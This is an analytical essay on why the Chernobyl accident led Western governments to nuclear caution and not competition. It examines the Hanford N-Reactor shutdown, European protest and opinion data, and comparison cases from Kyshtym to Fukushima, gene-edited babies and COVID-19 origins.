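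The Soviet Union was not ahead in civil nuclear power, and the superpowers were not competing over it. Civil reactors alone cannot show which of these facts better explains why the accident led to caution and not to a race.

### The Vienna meeting

Three months after the explosion, Western experts still knew little about its cause. On 5 August the General Accounting Office, which investigates for the US Congress, complained in *Comparison of DOE's Hanford N-Reactor With the Chernobyl Reactor* (1986) that Soviet information was incomplete and sometimes contradictory. Its investigators could not even establish that the graphite had burned.

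From 25 to 29 August, a Soviet delegation led by the chemist Valery Legasov presented a long report to experts at the IAEA in Vienna and answered their questions. A UK government file records that the agency's safety staff afterwards asked for another $2 million on top of a $6 million budget, and about 15 more professional posts.

The Soviet account was not completely frank. According to Reason's *Chernobyl Wasn't a Nuclear Disaster—It Was a Communist Disaster* (2026), a KGB memo in July had classified the "true causes of the accident" as secret. In Vienna the delegation mainly blamed the operators. This may have encouraged caution in the West, because every country has operators who break rules under pressure. The designers had also known about a defect and left it in place, which seems much more specific to the Soviet system. If the delegation had fully disclosed this, the Western nuclear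 industry would have had a better case that the accident was a Soviet problem.

The Vienna meeting came too late to have caused most of the caution. By the end of August, opposition to nuclear power had already jumped, the Dutch had postponed their plants, and the West German Social Democrats had adopted their phase-out policy. The meeting did give Western engineers and regulators the data they needed for their reviews.

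The wider thaw probably made people less inclined to suspect malice, but the Swedes had traced the plume to a reactor accident within hours anyway. The thaw also didn't make Western journalists gentle. GeoHistory's *Nuclear War* compares early coverage in two Soviet newspapers and The New York Times, and concludes that Western news services used the accident to shame Moscow, while Soviet reporters deflected attention by criticising the United States.

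### Fallout, reactors and protest

Hohenemser and Renn found that the rise in opposition to nuclear power roughly matched the dose each country received. But fallout doesn't fully explain the rise, because American opposition also grew, by 6 points, with almost no fallout. The amount of harm doesn't explain it well either. The Harvard physicist Wilson (1987) estimated that pollution from Soviet fuel burning did as much damage to health in Europe every year as Chernobyl would do in total. If that is even roughly right, people were responding to more than the number of illnesses, since the pollution never caused a comparable crisis.

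Western countries had reason to be cautious because they ran similar technology, but this does not predict how cautious they became. France relied on reactors more than any of its neighbours and changed least, while opposition rose steeply in Greece, which had no nuclear power stations.

In *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue* (1995), the sociologists Koopmans and Duyvendak argued that politics explained these differences better than fallout did. They counted the anti-nuclear protests reported in one national newspaper from each of West Germany, France, the Netherlands and Switzerland. After Chernobyl, protest surged in West Germany. Switzerland had a few large demonstrations, France had a few more protests than before but hardly more protesters, and the Netherlands saw no change.

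West German protesters were already organised when the accident happened. Less than a month earlier, 80,000 people had demonstrated against a plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel at Wackersdorf in Bavaria. The Social Democrats had opposed that plant since 1984, and after Chernobyl their state government in North Rhine-Westphalia refused to license a new type of reactor at Kalkar. The federal government also could not stop state and local officials from contradicting its reassurances. At Kehl, on the German side of the Rhine, children were not allowed to play on the grass. Across the river, the French authorities declared the lettuces around Strasbourg harmless, and no major French party disagreed.

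The Dutch case shows that a government can become cautious without pressure from street protests. With an election weeks away, Dutch ministers postponed the decision on new plants, and only a few dozen people came to the rallies that followed. Koopmans and Duyvendak count this as a lost opportunity for the protest movement, although the postponement was what the movement wanted. The Swiss government similarly postponed the controversial Kaiseraugst plant in October 1986.

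They also compared public opinion with how much of each country's nuclear programme had gone ahead. In the table, a positive balance means more people found the risks of nuclear power unacceptable than found it worthwhile. The Swiss figures come from referendums in 1979 and 1990.

| Country | Balance against nuclear power, 1978 | Balance, 1987 | Nuclear share of electricity planned in 1974 | Share reached by 1988 |
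|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | +2 | −3 | 68% | 70% |
| Belgium | +12 | +6 | 50% | 66% |
| Switzerland | −2 | +10 | 44% | 37% |
| West Germany | +11 | +19 | 47% | 34% |
| Britain | −32 | +1 | 43% | 19% |
| Netherlands | +26 | +27 | 43% | 5% |
| Italy | −24 | +46 | 43% | 0% |
| Denmark | −3 | +49 | 23% | 0% |

Koopmans and Duyvendak concluded that opinion had followed policy. They argued that people got used to reactors where they were built regardless, and took a halt in building as proof that something was wrong. This fits France and Belgium well but Italy less well, because Italians had turned strongly against nuclear power by 1987, before their country shut its last plants. The figures also span nine years and two major accidents, so they cannot isolate the effect of Chernobyl.

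The disagreement with Hohenemser and Renn is smaller than it looks, because people can change their minds about reactors without protesting. Fallout seems to have influenced how much opinion changed, while parties, elections and existing campaigns had more influence on what people and governments then did.

### The Hanford N-Reactor

The N-Reactor at Hanford, Washington, is the hardest test of these explanations because the United States needed it to compete with the Soviet Union. It had made plutonium for nuclear weapons since 1963, and its steam was sold to generate electricity. Physics Today's *DOE shuts N-Reactor for safety repairs but fears persist* estimated that it supplied about 20 per cent of the plutonium for American weapons. If rivalry rules out caution, we would expect the United States to have kept this reactor running.

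The N-Reactor looked a lot like Chernobyl, with a water-cooled graphite core and no concrete containment dome. Its building could withstand only 5 pounds per square inch above normal air pressure, compared with about 50 at a modern American power plant and 26 at Chernobyl. The reactor's metal fuel would also produce more hydrogen in an accident than Chernobyl's oxide fuel.

But the N-Reactor did not share the RBMK's worst fault. When its cooling water got hotter, its power tended to fall, according to GAO. It also had a separate cooling system for the graphite and a backup shutdown system that worked by gravity. Only 240 people lived within ten miles of the reactor.

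At first the Department of Energy, which owned the N-Reactor, insisted that all 11 of its reactors were safe. In July 1986 James Weaver, a congressman from Oregon, proposed closing the N-Reactor until safety reviews were complete. The department and the White House objected that the reactor had a superb safety record and that the weapons programme needed its plutonium, and the House of Representatives voted the proposal down.

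The department then asked six outside experts for separate reviews. All six agreed that an accident just like Chernobyl was impossible or implausible there, but they criticised the management and warned that the department had not properly studied the danger of a hydrogen explosion. Two of them, Louis Roddis and Harold Lewis, wanted the reactor closed soon unless the need for plutonium justified the extra danger to the public.

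Lewis also rejected the argument that the reactor's safety record showed it was safe. Twenty-three years without a major accident prove very little about one unique reactor. Even if the chance of such an accident were an intolerable 3 per cent a year, the reactor would have about an even chance of running for 23 years without one.

On 12 December the department said it would shut the reactor for six months and spend $50 million on safety. The Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl-Like Reactor in U.S. to Shut Down* quotes the department's under secretary, Joseph Salgado, as saying that national security did not allow a permanent closure. A Pentagon spokesman agreed that a six-month shutdown would not profoundly harm defence. Salgado rejected a permanent independent safety watchdog and a containment dome, which would not pay for itself on a reactor with so few years left. The reactor shut down in January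 1987 and never ran again.

A strong rival explanation is that the United States already had enough plutonium. Plutonium lasts for thousands of years and can be recovered from old warheads, and early in 1988 Energy Secretary John Herrington told Congress that the country had more than it needed. The reactor was also worn out. It was three years past its expected lifetime, and its graphite was swelling so much that Roddis expected it to reach the shielding above by 1990 or 1991. Renovations to keep it running beyond 2000 would have cost up to $1.2 billion.

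But nobody in the administration was describing the plutonium as surplus in 1986. The White House said in July that it was necessary, and Salgado was still saying so in December. The best reading is that Chernobyl caused the shutdown, and that the surplus and the reactor's age made it permanent. The department already expected to retire the reactor between 1990 and the mid-1990s, so the accident probably brought the closure forward by three to eight years. Hanford Site's *N Reactor*, the official account, attributes the 1987 shutdown to routine maintenance, refuelling and safety upgrades, and doesn't mention Chernobyl.

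So a country could become cautious without receiving fallout, and even during an arms race. The N-Reactor drew attention because it resembled Chernobyl, although only in part. Opponents were ready here too, including Weaver, environmental lawyers and the state's governor. Rivalry still delayed the shutdown and gave the department a reason to call it temporary.

### Weapons programmes and arms talks

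The reviews that followed Chernobyl also covered Savannah River in South Carolina, where three old reactors made tritium, a form of hydrogen that boosts the power of nuclear warheads. According to Physics Today's *DOE Wants New Weapons Reactors to Replace Aging, Troubled Ones*, safety concerns limited the reactors to 45 per cent of full power. Yet in August 1988 Herrington proposed spending $6.8 billion on two new reactors to make weapons material. One would replace the three at Savannah River and the other would go to Idaho, so that a failure at one site could not stop production.

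After Chernobyl, with the arms race still under way, the department gave up a plutonium reactor it could do without but asked for more capacity to make tritium. Tritium decays by about 5.5 per cent a year, so a stock that nobody replenishes shrinks by more than 40 per cent in ten years. Because the department needed tritium, it responded to safety concerns with lower reactor power and new designs. In the reactor planned for Idaho, rising heat would shut down the nuclear reaction, the opposite of what happened at Chernobyl.

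These plans were not a race in response to Chernobyl either. Herrington justified them by the age of the existing reactors and the needs of nuclear deterrence. The Cold War ended before the department could build either reactor.

Chernobyl's effect on arms control is harder to see. In his 14 May 1986 speech on the accident, Gorbachev extended a Soviet pause in nuclear testing until 6 August, the anniversary of Hiroshima, and offered to meet Reagan to discuss a test ban. The United States kept testing. The two leaders came close to agreeing on very deep cuts at Reykjavik that October, but the talks broke down over American missile defence. In December 1987 they signed a treaty to abolish their medium-range land-based missiles.

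In January 1986, three months before the accident, Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000. He later wrote that Chernobyl had made it much easier to imagine what a nuclear bomb would do, so the accident may have made him more determined to pursue a policy he had already chosen. No one has shown that it led Washington to make more or fewer concessions.

### The case that it was a Soviet failure

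Many people at the time saw no reason for Western caution because they thought the failure was Soviet. Western leaders came close to this position nine days after the explosion. G7's *Statement on the Implications of the Chernobyl Nuclear Accident* (1986), issued in Tokyo on 5 May, declared that nuclear power, "properly managed", would be used more and more widely. It said that each G7 country met "exacting standards", and it criticised Moscow for failing to provide prompt information. The American version had a more pointed title, G7's *Tokyo Economic Summit Conference Statement on the Soviet Nuclear Reactor Accident* (1986).

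The leaders could not have known whether the accident was relevant to their own reactors, because nobody outside the Soviet Union yet knew its cause. Japan, which chaired the summit, had decided beforehand to support nuclear power. The Japan Times (2017) describes declassified records that include a secret plan of 1 May for "reaffirming the necessity" of it. References to "radiation" and to "concerns" about the accident were removed from the draft statement. A former official who worked on the summit recalled that nobody in the government or the industry thought Japan's plants might be dangerous too.

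The 2026 essay in Reason makes the argument most fully, concluding that the problem was communism, not nuclear power. Soviet planners rushed into nuclear power in the late 1960s and left out containment buildings, which would have raised the cost of a plant by 25 to 30 per cent. KGB reports described bad concrete and theft at the Chernobyl site in 1973, serious construction violations in 1978 and dangerous technical flaws in 1984. The government kept earlier accidents secret, and the plant's deputy chief engineer later testified that nobody had told him about the ones at similar reactors.

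Much of the argument that the Soviet system caused the Chernobyl explosion is convincing. Secrecy stopped operators from learning about faults, and officials who had to meet a plan had good reason not to ask for expensive safety features. But that does not mean Western countries had nothing to worry about.

Some early attempts to show this were poor. *More Similarities Than We'd Like* (Bolef, 1986), in the St. Louis Post-Dispatch, compared Chernobyl with the fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, on the theory that fire had destroyed the cables for Chernobyl's safety equipment. The fires at Chernobyl turned out to be a result of the accident, not its cause.

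A much better argument came from the fallout. In June 1986, scientists including Hohenemser used measurements from West Germany to estimate that Chernobyl had released about as much radioactivity as the worst accident imagined for a Western water-cooled reactor in a 1975 American Physical Society study. Hohenemser and Renn reported in 1988 that the Soviet data presented in Vienna largely confirmed the estimate. All of the core's noble gases had escaped, along with as much as half of its iodine, tellurium and caesium and 3 to 6 per cent of most other materials. The main difference was that Chernobyl also threw out bits of fuel, including plutonium.

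This shows that a Western reactor could do comparable harm if its core melted and its containment failed, but not that such an accident was anywhere near as likely. Defenders of Western reactors were mostly talking about how likely an accident was, and critics about how much harm it could do, so both could be right. A very unlikely accident may still be worth guarding against if it could contaminate half a continent, and West Germany installed filtered vents for that purpose.

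The American weapons reactors are harder to reconcile with the "communist disaster" argument. The Department of Energy ran them, judged their safety itself and had production goals to meet. Lewis complained that the N-Reactor was managed like a "family operation", with no outside pressure to do better. The department had the same faults that Reason blames on the Soviet system.

Operators also made mistakes like those at Chernobyl. In August 1988, six days after Herrington announced the new reactors, the staff at Savannah River had trouble restarting one of the old ones because helium-3, which absorbs neutrons, had built up inside. They pulled out more control rods, and the power surged suddenly. The Chernobyl operators had withdrawn their rods for much the same reason, to overcome xenon. The surge at Savannah River never exceeded 1 per cent of the authorised power, according to the department,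 and nobody was hurt. But the operators had carried on as if nothing unusual had happened, even though Chernobyl had shown the danger two years earlier.

Communism made these faults worse and much harder to correct. In the United States, outside experts could publish damning reviews, reporters could investigate and a governor could complain. This openness is an advantage, but it only helps if people believe an accident could happen at home and look for the causes.

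### How the readings competed in the news

Both sides already had their arguments in 1986. In *Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power* (1989), the sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani traced American coverage of nuclear power back to 1945. They sorted it into "packages", each with a central idea for interpreting events. In the "progress" package, nuclear power is a technical achievement that will make life better, and accidents are problems for engineers to solve. In the "runaway" package, people have built something they can no longer control. In the "public accountability" package, the problem is companies and officials who put profit or convenience first and hide the risks.

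The same accident means something different in each package. Believers in progress saw Chernobyl as the result of backward engineers handling an advanced technology, while people who saw nuclear power as a runaway technology saw the disaster that critics had long predicted. The Soviet government's silence fitted the accountability package particularly well, because people who already suspected their own officials of hiding things could see the Soviet Union as an extreme case of the same behaviour.

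The progress package once faced little competition. *Three Mile Island and the Ultimate Indivisibility of the Atom* describes how praise for the "peaceful atom" calmed fears about nuclear weapons by promising abundant energy and celebrating American ingenuity. Koopmans and Duyvendak point out that the partial meltdown of a reactor in the United States in the 1960s attracted little attention. Few people then had a way of talking about nuclear power that made such an event important.

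American news coverage was already critical of nuclear power before Chernobyl. An analysis of major media from 1970 to 1983, published in The Christian Science Monitor a few weeks after the accident, found twice as many anti-nuclear as pro-nuclear stories on network television and in the leading news magazines. Among the experts quoted on television, critics outnumbered supporters by more than five to one. Big Think's *Going Nuclear*, by the communication researcher Matthew Nisbet, argues that Chernobyl strengthened the ideas of runaway technology and public accountability, which had dominated since Three Mile Island. Few reporters compared the accident with the safety record of American plants.

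The "Soviet failure" reading therefore started at a disadvantage in the American news, even though the President had signed a statement supporting it. The industry kept pursuing it. Bisconti describes 50 interviews that tested possible messages. One of the two most successful themes was that such an accident "could not happen here" because American plants had containment and Chernobyl did not.

In Japan, the older way of talking about nuclear power continued after Chernobyl. Abe (2013), in *Risk Assessment of Nuclear Power by Japanese Newspapers*, studied editorials from after the accident in three national papers and found that their writers called for better safety but never seriously discussed giving up nuclear power.

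Gamson and Modigliani treated the news and public opinion as parallel systems, each with its own ways of making sense of events, rather than as cause and effect. American opposition rose by only 6 points despite the unfavourable coverage. The packages help explain which arguments came easily to people in 1986, but they are less useful for predicting how many would change their minds.

### Ranking the explanations

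The ranking below puts first the explanations without which the outcome would most likely have been different.

| Rank | Explanation | What it accounts for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The accident showed no Soviet lead | Why nobody raced, even in weapons material | Does not explain why anyone slowed down |
| 2 | The West ran related technology | Why a Soviet accident raised doubts about Western plants | France relied on reactors most and changed least |
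| 3 | Civil power was outside the superpower contest | Why caution was cheap | The N-Reactor closed although it was inside the contest |
| 4 | Movements and parties were ready | Which governments changed their plans | The Dutch postponed their plants almost without protest |
| 5 | Fallout landed on Western soil | How far opinion moved in each country | Americans became more cautious with almost none |
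| 6 | Relations were thawing and Moscow was fairly frank in Vienna | How quickly engineers and diplomats could work together | Most of the reaction came earlier |

The most important reason is that Chernobyl revealed no Soviet lead, which explains the caution about both kinds of reactor. If the accident had revealed a secret Soviet method of making plutonium twice as fast, the United States would very probably have tried to copy it anyway. The second most important reason is that the West had related technology, because without it there would have been nothing at home to restrict.

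Movements and parties rank above fallout as explanations because the question is about what countries did. That order would be hard to justify if the question were only about public opinion, because opposition to nuclear power closely followed the radiation dose.

The placing of the superpower contest is the least certain, because it depends heavily on comparing plutonium at Hanford with tritium at Savannah River. The reactors at both sites were also so old that the Department of Energy would soon have had to replace or close them anyway.

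## Do other foreign accidents fit the pattern?

The six explanations for the Western reaction to Chernobyl are based on that accident alone, so they need testing on other events. Three of the cases below were Soviet, one was Japanese, one was Chinese, and one may have begun in a Chinese laboratory. For each, we can ask how other countries learned of it, whom it harmed, whether anyone suspected it was deliberate, whether the observing country used the same technology, and what that country then did at home. The observing country is usually the United States.

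### The Kyshtym explosion of 1957

On 29 September 1957, a tank of radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, a plant in the southern Urals that made plutonium for Soviet bombs. The tank's cooling had failed and nobody had noticed. The accident is named after the nearby town of Kyshtym. According to Rabl's *The Nuclear Disaster of Kyshtym 1957 and the Politics of the Cold War* (2012), radioactive material settled over an area where 270,000 people lived, and the authorities moved out more than 11,000 of them and demolished over 20 villages.

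The CIA heard of it within about eighteen months. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* includes the agency's early reports. One from March 1959 describes a city where the food shops closed and new supplies arrived by train and truck two days later. It also describes residents' anger at a few leading citizens who wore small radiation counters that others could not get.

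The CIA published none of this. Western readers learned of the explosion from *Two decades of dissidence* (Medvedev, 1976), an article by a Soviet biologist living in England. A year later, according to NZPA's *C.I.A. accused of hiding news of Soviet N-disaster*, an American campaign group obtained the CIA's reports and accused the agency of hiding the accident for nearly 20 years.

American officials reacted by doubting that waste could explode. In January 1978 Dale Myers, the under secretary of energy, wrote to a congressional committee chairman that the department's safety analysts could not conceive of a credible accident of that kind. Myers also assumed that the Soviet Union had stored its waste much as the United States did, which would have made an explosion in a Soviet tank a strong reason to inspect the American ones. The department instead trusted its own analysis and concluded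 that something other than a waste explosion had happened in the Urals.

The CIA's *The Kyshtym Nuclear Accident* (1978), an October memo to the agency's director, also dismissed a massive waste explosion as "a scientifically incredible event". It advised against publishing an account of the accident because Americans were arguing fiercely about reactor safety and nuclear waste, and the agency might "get caught in the middle". Rabl believes the CIA had kept quiet all along to protect the young nuclear industry and avoid questions about Hanford, the American plutonium site. The memo supports that for 1978, but it does not explain the agency's silence in 1959, when it had ordinary reasons to protect its sources inside the Soviet Union.

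The Soviet government admitted the 1957 explosion in June 1989. It said nobody had been hurt, though some CIA sources had spoken of hundreds of deaths (Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident*). That December, the Los Angeles Times opinion article *Fiddling as Nuclear Disaster Brews* (1989) argued that the same thing could happen at Hanford or Savannah River.

In the 1950s, Hanford put about 140 tonnes of ferrocyanide into 18 waste tanks, where it could explode if it became dry, concentrated and hot enough. *Danger of Explosion at Nuclear Plant Covered Up, Energy Dept. Probe Says* (Lippman 1990) reported that staff and contractors had known since the 1970s that tanks at the site could explode, but had not told their superiors. At a Senate hearing that July, John Glenn of Ohio compared the danger with Kyshtym. The Energy Department's head of waste management, who had just visited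 Kyshtym, replied that Hanford's waste was cool enough to be safe. In October, *Nuclear Energy* (GAO 1990), a report by congressional investigators, concluded that too little was known to rule out a spontaneous explosion.

Congress passed a law the following month that required the department to list its dangerous tanks and, from March 1991, barred it from adding high-level waste to them in most circumstances (U.S. Code, *Safety measures for waste tanks at Hanford Nuclear Reservation*). Six years of tests showed that heat, radiation and alkaline chemicals had already destroyed almost all the ferrocyanide (Cash, Meacham and colleagues, *Resolution of the Hanford Site Ferrocyanide Safety Issue*).

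Kyshtym was only one reason for the law. One Hanford tank was regularly releasing bursts of hydrogen, and a 1984 study had already warned of explosions. Still, the Kyshtym accident had no visible effect on American waste storage while officials thought it impossible, and it became an argument for new rules soon after the Soviet Union confirmed it.

### The Sverdlovsk anthrax leak of 1979

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and at least 68 people died. According to Wampler and Blanton (2001), *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, an émigré newspaper in Frankfurt printed a vague report of the accident that October. American analysts then went back to satellite pictures from the spring and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the compound.

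Moscow blamed infected meat. Washington concluded quite early that the leak was an accident, but it cared much more about what had leaked. A 1972 treaty banned biological weapons, and a release that large suggested the Soviet Union was making them. Washington made this accusation just after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the Reagan administration later combined it with a charge that Soviet allies were spraying a poison called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia. Investigators never substantiated the yellow rain charge.

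The facts took thirteen years to establish, and in the meantime politics could shape what all sides said about the outbreak. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and long-standing opponent of biological weapons, told the Senate in 1989 that the evidence favoured the Soviet explanation. In February 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, told President Bush that the military had caused the outbreak. Meselson was then able to take a team to the city. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (Meselson et al., 1994) found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running downwind from the laboratory. People who had worked in the Soviet programme later said that maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter.

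The remaining dispute is over how much anthrax was released. Meselson put it at no more than a gram, which could have come from defensive research that the treaty allowed. American weapons experts thought it must have been pounds. A Soviet defector who had helped run the weapons programme said Compound 19 produced anthrax on an industrial scale, which makes the higher figure more plausible.

The Sverdlovsk leak does not seem to have led to stricter rules for American laboratories, even though the American military also worked with anthrax and any laboratory could make a mistake like the missing filter. The United States had ended its own biological weapons programme in 1969, so it had no equivalent to restrict, and its officials treated Sverdlovsk as proof of Soviet cheating. The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab* reports that American military spending on research into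 such diseases grew six-fold during the 1980s, to $90 million a year. The newspaper does not connect the increase to Sverdlovsk, and fear of the wider Soviet programme would explain it at least as well.

An accident can therefore produce the reaction we would expect from a capability or aggression shock, if what it exposes is a weapon.

### The shooting down of flight 007 in 1983

On 1 September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, which had strayed over Soviet territory on its way from Alaska to Seoul. All 269 people on board died, including an American congressman. American and Japanese listening posts had recorded the Soviet pilot, and the US secretary of state, George Shultz, announced the attack the same day. The Soviet government at first denied shooting down the aircraft, then said it had been spying.

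In an address on 5 September, President Reagan called the attack a "crime against humanity" and said the Soviet pilot could not have mistaken the Boeing 747 for anything but an airliner (Ronald Reagan Presidential Library, *KAL Massacre II*). But his own intelligence agencies had concluded by the second day that the Soviets thought they were chasing an American reconnaissance plane, according to a State Department letter quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets May Have Erred on KAL Jet*. Nobody has established whether Reagan had read their assessment.

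Ten years later the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, examined the flight recorders after Russia handed them over. ICAO's *Summary of Findings and Conclusions* confirms that Soviet ground controllers assumed the target was an American RC-135 spy plane, and that nothing suggested the airliner's crew knew they were off course. The crew had apparently left the autopilot on a fixed compass heading, or switched it to automatic navigation too late for it to work.

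So the Soviet Union had deliberately fired at an aircraft it had not properly identified. A CIA historian quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Death of Korean Air Lines Flight 007* (2013) thought this was closer to criminally negligent manslaughter than to premeditated murder. Reagan presented a largely reckless act as pure aggression.

Reagan also dismissed the idea that Western air forces might do the same: "Is this a practice of other countries in the world? The answer is no." In July 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people.

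The administration used the Korean disaster to argue for military spending, and in the same address Reagan quoted a senator's case for a new nuclear missile, the MX. But the votes in Congress barely changed:

| Vote in the House of Representatives, 1983 | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Amendment to remove the MX from the defence bill, 20 July | 207 | 220 |
| Amendment to remove $2.2 billion for the MX, 1 November | 208 | 217 |

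The figures come from Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 248* (1983) and *98th Congress > House > Vote 409* (1983). Both amendments failed, and the majority for the missile was slightly smaller after the attack than before it. The House approved the year's final defence authorisation by 266 votes to 152 on 15 September (Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 322* (1983)). Reagan called that vote a firm statement of American resolve, but the House had passed its own version by a wider margin, 305 to 114, in July. The two bills differed, so the smaller margin doesn't show that the attack reduced support for the Pentagon, but it does show that angry speeches are poor evidence of a policy change.

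The attack also led to some caution. The White House offered civil aircraft free use of GPS, the military satellite navigation system then under development. In May 1984 all 152 members of ICAO approved a treaty amendment against using weapons on civil aircraft, and the Soviet delegates joined the applause (NZPA-Reuter's *Ban on shooting at civil planes approved*). The amendment needed 102 ratifications and did not take effect until 1998.

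### Fukushima in 2011

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactor cores melted. People around the world watched the explosions on television. More than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. The UN's scientific committee on radiation has found no illness among residents that it could attribute to radiation, but the evacuation led to many deaths, especially among the old and sick.

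Fukushima made several Western countries more cautious about nuclear power than Chernobyl had, even though nobody suspected the accident was deliberate and Japan was an ally with a reputation for excellent engineering. This suggests that Western caution after Chernobyl did not depend on distrust of the Soviet Union. The German chancellor, Angela Merkel, had extended the lives of Germany's reactors months before the accident. Four days after the tsunami she ordered the oldest ones to shut down for three months, and by the end of June parliament had voted to close all the country's reactors by 2022. In a referendum that June, 94 per cent of Italian voters rejected a return to nuclear power, and the Swiss government decided not to replace its reactors.

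Almost no fallout from Fukushima reached Germany, and German reactors faced nothing like a Pacific tsunami. Merkel said that an accident in a country as technologically advanced as Japan had changed her view of the risk. In 1986 German ministers could say that Soviet engineers were careless, but few people would have believed the same of the Japanese. However, a Japanese parliamentary commission later called the disaster man-made and blamed it on collusion between the government, the regulator and the plant's owner.

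The American nuclear regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, saw no need for immediate changes after Chernobyl. A year after Fukushima, it ordered every American plant to prepare for a long loss of power and to install better instruments in its spent fuel pools. It also ordered stronger vents for 31 reactors with containments like those at Fukushima or of a closely related type. The commission reacted much more strongly to the accident in reactors like American ones, even though Japan was a friendly country.

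Countries can learn from a rival's nuclear accident too. China had poor relations with Japan, but it stopped approving new reactors within a week of the Fukushima accident and did not resume until late 2012.

After the Fukushima accident, France and Britain reviewed safety and carried on with nuclear power. Germany had a strong anti-nuclear movement and state elections in March 2011. As after Chernobyl, domestic politics strongly influenced how far each government went.

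### He Jiankui's gene-edited babies

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, twin girls. He had used CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, to try to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells, in embryos whose fathers had the virus. An American magazine broke the news on 25 November, and three days later He defended the work at a conference in Hong Kong.

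Critics objected that the editing was imprecise, that safer ways to prevent infection already existed, and that the girls could pass any errors on to their descendants. Nobody thought He Jiankui meant to harm them. The conference organisers called the work irresponsible, and more than 100 Chinese scientists condemned it in an open letter.

China also acted against He. In January 2019 investigators in Guangdong province concluded that he had deliberately evaded oversight and used forged ethics papers. That December a Shenzhen court found that three babies had been born, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. China later made it a crime to implant edited embryos.

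This made it easy to blame one scientist, He Jiankui. It was also hard to blame only China, because he had trained at two American universities, an American who had supervised him had been involved in the project, and several other American scientists had known about the plans and not reported them.

The United States was already cautious, and since 2015 Congress had barred its drug regulator from considering any trial in which doctors would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. The ban has to be renewed each year, and in May 2019 a House subcommittee left it out of a draft budget. The full committee restored it a few weeks later, after members cited the Chinese case. In March 2019, 18 scientists from seven countries, including two pioneers of CRISPR, called for a worldwide moratorium.

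He Jiankui's experiment was the first of its kind, but no race followed. Many laboratories could have edited and implanted an embryo and had chosen not to, so the twins' birth revealed no Chinese lead for other countries to close. American companies and the armed forces also gave up almost nothing by keeping the ban, which makes this an easy test of caution.

### The suspected laboratory origin of COVID-19

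The COVID-19 pandemic harmed the observing countries far more than any of the other events. Authorities in Wuhan, China, reported a cluster of pneumonia cases on 31 December 2019, and more than a million Americans have since died of the disease. Nobody knows whether the virus passed to people from animals, perhaps at a Wuhan market, or escaped during research. Wuhan has a large institute that studies bat coronaviruses.

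Official findings conflict. A joint study by the World Health Organization (WHO) and China in March 2021 called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely", but the WHO's director-general said the idea needed more investigation. In June 2025 a later WHO advisory group found that the available evidence favoured a natural origin, but it could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not supplied the data it asked for. American intelligence agencies are divided. The FBI, the Department of Energy and, since January 2025, the CIA have favoured a laboratory origin, the last two with low confidence. Several others have leaned towards natural infection, also with low confidence. The agencies agree that China did not develop the virus as a weapon.

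Hostility to China grew without any such finding. Pew surveys found that 47 per cent of Americans had an unfavourable view of China in 2018 and 73 per cent in the summer of 2020. Nearly half of that rise had come by 2019, during a trade dispute and before the pandemic. Most of the public anger in 2020 was about how China had handled the outbreak and what it had concealed, which people could resent wherever the virus came from.

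The suspicion also fed into American limits on research. On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an order on "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that could make a germ more harmful or more transmissible, with potentially serious consequences for society. The text, White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), directs officials to:

- end federal funding for such research in "countries of concern", such as China, and wherever oversight is inadequate
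- suspend federally funded work of this kind in the United States, at least until a new policy is ready
- write that policy within 120 days, and a plan for privately funded research within 180
- make institutions that break the rules liable to lose federal life-science grants for up to five years

The order contains no finding on where COVID-19 came from, but it says the disease "revealed the risk of such practices", which makes sense only if research might have caused it. Fierce Biotech's *Trump's new executive order targets gain-of-function research, citing unsupported 'lab leak' theory* overstates the case against a lab leak, since several American agencies consider a laboratory origin more likely than not. The order uses the word "recklessness" only once, to criticize the Biden administration for allowing the research at home and paying for it abroad. Trump was blaming a political opponent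 at least as much as a foreign rival.

US officials were worried about this research long before the pandemic. In October 2014 the government stopped new funding for some experiments on influenza viruses and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, partly because of accidents in its own laboratories. It lifted the pause in 2017. The Biden administration issued a broader policy in 2024. On 5 May 2025, the day before that policy was due to take effect, Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. COVID-19 probably made stricter limits more popular, particularly among Republicans.

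In the same order, Trump combined this caution with a commitment to keep the United States the global leader in biotechnology and in defences against biological threats.

### Comparing the six cases

| Event | How it became known | Who was harmed | Intent suspected? | Same technology at home? | Response at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyshtym, 1957 | An exile's article in 1976, CIA files in 1977, Soviet admission in 1989 | Soviet citizens, number disputed | No | Yes, but officials denied that waste could explode | Almost none until 1990, then a law on waste tanks |
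| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Émigré reports and satellite pictures, Russian admission in 1992 | At least 68 people in the city | Not in the leak, but in the weapons work behind it | Defensive research only | Accusations of treaty-breaking, more spending on research |
| Flight 007, 1983 | Intercepted radio, announced the same day | 269 people from many countries | Yes, wrongly as to the target | Yes, but Reagan denied that the West would do the same | Sanctions and calls for military spending, some aviation safety measures |
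| Fukushima, 2011 | Live television | Japanese residents, mainly through evacuation | No | Yes | Closures in Germany, new safety orders in the United States |
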